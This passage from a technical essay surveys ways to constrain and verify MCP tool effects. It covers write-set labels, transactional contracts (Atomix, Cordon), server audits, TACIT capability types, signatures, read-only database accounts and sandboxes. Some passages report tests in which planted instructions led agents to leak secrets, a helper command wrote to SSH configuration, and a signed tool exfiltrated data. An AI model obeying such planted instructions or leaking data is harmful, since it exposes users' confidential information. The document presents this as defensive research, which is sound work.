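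### A label that lists what changes

None of these proposals would give an agent a write set. Suppose somebody proposed a `writes` label that listed the fluents a tool may change. The maintainers have published five questions for judging new labels, and the answers for this one might be:

- **What would a host do differently?** It could keep every old fact that isn't on the list.
- **Does the label need trust to be useful?** Yes, because a single omission can leave the agent with a false fact.
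- **Could `_meta` handle it instead?** This field holds an organisation's own metadata. It would be enough for a company that writes both the server and the host, but other hosts would ignore it.
- **Does it help with combinations of tools?** Yes, since two lists that overlap warn of a conflict.
- **Is it a hint or a contract?** It is a contract, because its value depends on its being true.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers recommend enforcing contracts elsewhere, so a write-set label, the closest to a set of frame axioms, would probably fail their test, although it does well on usefulness. They suggest trying new ideas in `_meta` first, which seems sensible for write sets within one company.

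Another option is to have the tool's users write the declarations. *DADL* (Dunkel, 2026) describes a format in which an organisation keeps one file for each web service it uses. The file lists the requests that each tool can send and gives the tool an access level: read, write, admin or dangerous. One shared program makes all the requests, so they don't pass through a third party's server. A reviewer can determine from the file every address a tool can contact, except for tools that contain their own code, which the format flags.

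The reviewer still has to know what the service does with each request. Dunkel gives the example of a GET request to `/admin/reset-cache`, which counts as dangerous even though GET is supposed to be safe. The format doesn't enforce the levels. If a tool marked "read" calls one marked "dangerous", what happens depends on the program that runs them. Dunkel advises applying the stricter level.

### Contracts for retrying and undoing

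Even a complete write set wouldn't prevent most of the eight anomalies in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. For these, Trofimov and Novikov propose transactional contracts, which are reusable declarations of how a tool behaves when something goes wrong. Besides the idempotency key, which lets a server recognise a retry, a contract could include:

- a status query, with which the agent can find out whether a payment went through after the reply got lost
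- a compensation, meaning an action that makes up for an earlier one, together with what it needs and what counts as success
- a quote, which gives a price without booking anything
- a hold, which reserves something until a stated time

With quotes, the agent that overspent its travel budget would have seen the total before buying anything. Trofimov and Novikov also want contracts to distinguish established properties from assumed or unknown ones. MCP's labels can't do this, because `idempotentHint: true` looks the same whether its author tested the tool or guessed.

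Some programs already run agents' calls as transactions, using declarations that they keep outside MCP. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, put a small adapter in front of each tool. The adapter declares which resources a call may touch, supplies an idempotency key and assigns the effect to a class. The class determines what happens next:

1. Atomix carries out a reversible effect, such as a hotel booking, at once. If the transaction fails, it runs the compensation.
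2. It postpones a bufferable effect, such as a write to a local file, until the transaction commits.
3. It holds back an irreversible effect, such as an email, and tells the agent that the message is in a queue. The email goes out only if the transaction commits.

A transaction also has to wait for earlier work on the same resources. Each transaction T has a number e(T), and each resource r has a counter, its frontier, which reaches e only when every lower-numbered transaction that touches r has finished. T may commit when

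frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T reads or changes.

If an earlier transaction changes something that a later one has read, Atomix cancels the later one so that it can restart with current facts. This is a useful substitute for a frame axiom. The agent doesn't need to prove in advance that issue 12 will stay open, because Atomix detects the change if another agent closes it. However, Atomix detects only changes that pass through its adapters, so it misses changes a colleague makes in a browser.

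Mohammadi and colleagues tested the email gate with 500 messages that should not have gone out, because the task had failed, timed out or otherwise become invalid.

| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| no transactions | 500 |
| compensate afterwards | 400 |
| restart from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the sending tool in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 valid messages in a matching test. Two other methods also sent no invalid ones, though each needed more tool-specific code. Atomix depends on correct declarations, and in the last row a single wrong class let most of the invalid messages through. A resource list that is too broad only makes transactions wait for each other unnecessarily, but one that is too narrow can let conflicting changes both go through.

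*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) relies less on declarations for files. Cordon runs the agent's commands in a copy of the workspace, records which files they create, change or delete, and queues outgoing messages. It then checks the whole task before copying the changes back and releasing the messages. In one test, the agent ran a routine-looking helper command while investigating a problem with a shop's checkout. The command added data to a configuration path for SSH, a program for logging in to other computers. The request to run the command did not show this write, but Cordon detected it in the copy and blocked it.

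Without Cordon or another added defence, the agent's harmful effects went through in all 45 risky workflows in the test. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped the effects in 14 workflows and detected them too late in another five, while Cordon stopped them in all 45. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score probably overstates Cordon's effectiveness.

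A transaction can also delay indirect effects, since nobody can react to an email that is still in the queue. But the email has to go out eventually. If a task ends with two irreversible effects on different services and the second fails, neither Atomix nor Cordon can undo the first.

### Checking the code

Another approach is to leave the declaration as it is and check it against the code, by reading the code (static analysis) or by running it and recording what it does (dynamic analysis).

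Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, built a program that combines static and dynamic analysis. The static part searches code and tool descriptions for suspicious patterns, such as a command that opens a file for writing. The dynamic part runs the server in an isolated container and sends malicious inputs to its tools, while a monitor in the operating system records file access, network connections and commands. If the monitor recorded a file write by a tool labelled read-only, the label would probably be false.

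They tried both parts on nine servers that somebody had made vulnerable on purpose:

| Servers | Flagged by static analysis | Flagged by dynamic analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in Python | 2 | 2 |
| 7 in JavaScript | 0 | 7 |

This doesn't show that running code works better than reading it. The static part's zero came from its lack of JavaScript support. The test also had no harmless servers, so a program that flagged everything would have scored nine out of nine. Five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to misleading names. The monitor may have been scoring something these servers had in common, such as what they do when they start up.

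Running a tool under a monitor can show that its read-only label is false but can't prove it true, because the label has to hold for every argument in every situation and each run tests only one combination. For example, if `list_overdue_issues` archives very old issues and the test database contains none, the monitor will record no write, however many times the tool runs.

Static analysis can cover every case if it follows all paths through the code, as a compiler with an effect system does. Searching for patterns can miss a write that happens in a library or under an unfamiliar name. Neither method detects rules that a customer adds later, and users of a remote server usually don't have its code to analyze.

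### Types for code that agents write

An agent can also write a short program that calls several tools, and a compiler can check that program before it runs. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, do this with TACIT, an MCP server that accepts programs in the language Scala 3. It uses an experimental feature called capture checking. A capability is a value that gives access to something, such as a file, and the type of each function records which capabilities the function can use. If `f` gives access to one file, a function that writes text to that file has the type

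`String ->{f} Unit`

The braces list everything the function might use, and the compiler rejects a function that uses anything else. This is close to a compiler-checked write set. A function with nothing in the braces is pure, so it can't write to a file or send a request.

TACIT uses pure functions to protect secrets. When an agent opens a confidential file, it receives the text in a sealed container and can process the contents only with pure functions, whose results stay sealed. For example, the agent can have a trusted language model summarise a confidential report and store the summary in a confidential file without ever seeing the text itself.

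Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, many of them with planted instructions to reveal secrets. No secret appeared in either agent's output, but with the container switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in eleven. Writing Scala didn't make agents noticeably worse. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models did between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points better than with ordinary tool calls. The one model tested on programming tasks did 1.6 points worse. *LACUNA* (2026) uses the same feature in a different design, where a model fills in gaps in a program and the code for each gap can use only the capabilities available at that point.

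The guarantee covers only the agent's code, not the tools it calls. The compiler can establish that a program doesn't use the network, but not what the airline's computer does after the program calls `cancelReservation`. It can't check external commands either, so the only control on them is a list of permitted commands. The guarantee also assumes that TACIT's own library is correct, and a program could still leak a little information through how long it takes to run. Capability types therefore address missing scope and false declarations on the agent's side of the call, but not indirect effects on the tool's side.

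### What a signature proves

Many publishers sign their software so that a user's computer can verify who released it and that nobody has altered it since. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signature doesn't show what the software does, because it covers a hidden routine in the same way as the code around it.

They demonstrated this with a signed tool that extracted text from scanned documents by sending them to an outside service. The tool worked, but it also kept documents from earlier calls. When the user scanned an invoice, the tool could also send a previously scanned salary sheet to the service, which had permission to see invoices but not salaries.

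A signature is still useful when combined with a check. If a company has audited one version of a server and accepts only that version, changed code won't be accepted under the old approval. The signature lets the company apply the audit's result to the copy on the user's machine, though it doesn't improve the audit itself.

### A database account that cannot write

A company can also make a read-only label true by removing the tool's ability to write. If the project manager's company runs the issue tracker itself, the administrator can create a database account that may read the tracker's tables but not change them, and require `run_query` to use that account. The database then enforces the limit, regardless of the tool's code or label.

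| What the tool tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| delete an issue | the database refuses |
| update the date on which someone last viewed an issue | the database refuses this too, because it is a write |
| call a stored function that runs with its owner's permissions | the function may write, unless the administrator has blocked it |
| compare each of 100,000 issues with every other | the query runs through 10 billion pairs and may slow the tracker for everybody |
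| read confidential comments | the query runs, and the comments go to the model |
| email the results to a stranger | the database can't prevent it |

Four of the agent's eight fluents are in this database. Once the administrator has dealt with the stored functions, the agent has a frame fact for each of these four fluents without trusting the tool's author. The other four, such as the inboxes and the calendar, are in other systems. If the administrator also blocks the tool's server from connecting to anything but the database, the tool can't change those directly either.

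This also protects against many indirect effects. Database triggers normally respond to changes, so a tool that can't change anything doesn't set them off. But reading can still have effects. The database may log every query, and a separate security service may copy that log and alert someone if an account runs an unusual number of searches. The alert arrives in an inbox, so the frame fact about inboxes is false again. The account also doesn't stop a colleague from closing issue 12 while the agent is reading, so it guarantees only that the tool won't cause a change.

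Permissions help less with tools that have to write. Suppose `close_issue` may change only the issues table, but closing an issue fires a trigger that adds the hours worked to the customer's bill. Depending on how the administrator set up the trigger, the database will either refuse to close the issue or let the trigger use its own permissions to change the bill, despite the limit on `close_issue`.

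Customers of an outside service can't create database accounts there, but they can often give an agent a credential that only permits reading. The Model Context Protocol allows a server to list only the tools a credential permits, so such an agent might never be offered `delete_project`. These permissions can be coarse, however. Morrow describes a tool in GitHub's MCP server that reads both public and private repositories and has to request access to the private ones even if the user wants only public data.

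### Limits on files and networks

For a server that runs on the user's own machine, a sandbox can enforce limits as the database account did. Huang and colleagues recommend giving a server access only to the directories it needs, preferably read-only, and restricting its network access. If those directories are read-only, a tool that is supposed to extract text from a document can't leave extra files in them, whether its author forgot about the files or hid them.

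Limits on network destinations don't stop a tool from sending data to a permitted address. In the test with the signed tool, Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic blocked every attempt to contact an address that wasn't permitted. It didn't stop the salary sheet in any trial, because the sheet went to a permitted address. Aun and colleagues then generated 91 variants of malicious tools. A list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's address and none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted one.

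Aun and colleagues try to prevent leaks by controlling what the tool receives. Each call runs in fresh copies of the tool that have never held user data, and each copy gets only the documents that its destination may see. The copy that contacts the text service never had the salary sheet, so it cannot leak it. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, whereas the methods they compared it with leaked in 5.9 to 74.5 percent of runs. The method addresses only disclosure. The tool can still send a delete command to a permitted service that accepts one.

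### Dry runs and comparing states

If an agent can't rely on a tool's declaration and nobody can restrict the tool, the agent can try to observe what a call changes. In a dry run before the call, the server works out and reports what the call would do without carrying it out. In a database, the agent can make the changes inside a transaction, inspect them and roll them back, which also shows the effects of most triggers.

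A dry run has the same author as the tool, so a dishonest server can return a false preview as easily as a false label. An honest server may leave out effects in other systems, because it can't find out what the receiver of a webhook will do without sending it. Cancelling the changes made in a dry run doesn't always undo everything. Some databases don't reuse numbers they have already assigned, so after a dry run that created an issue, the next real issue may skip a number. The state can also change between the dry run and the real call.

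The alternative is to record the relevant facts before the call and compare them afterwards. For fluents that the agent can read, this catches both direct and indirect effects without relying on the tool author's honesty, provided that the agent reads the fluents through a different channel. But checking the tracker's 500 fluents before and after a call takes 1,000 lookups, and avoiding lookups was one of the main reasons for wanting frame axioms.

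To save time, Cordon's file snapshots skip directories that change often, including the one where the version-control program Git keeps its own data, so the comparison misses changes there. Chen and colleagues also tested how well Git itself could undo an agent's failed step. Git's ordinary restore commands left a median of 73 differences, mostly because Git doesn't track every file. Adding a command that removes untracked files eliminated the differences in most tasks, but it still failed where the agent had changed a file's permissions.

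A comparison shows that something changed, but not who changed it. If issue 12 was open before the call and closed afterwards, either the tool or a colleague may have closed it. The agent also has to choose when to check. A second after it withdraws an offer, every record may look correct even though the supplier has already posted its order for the steel.
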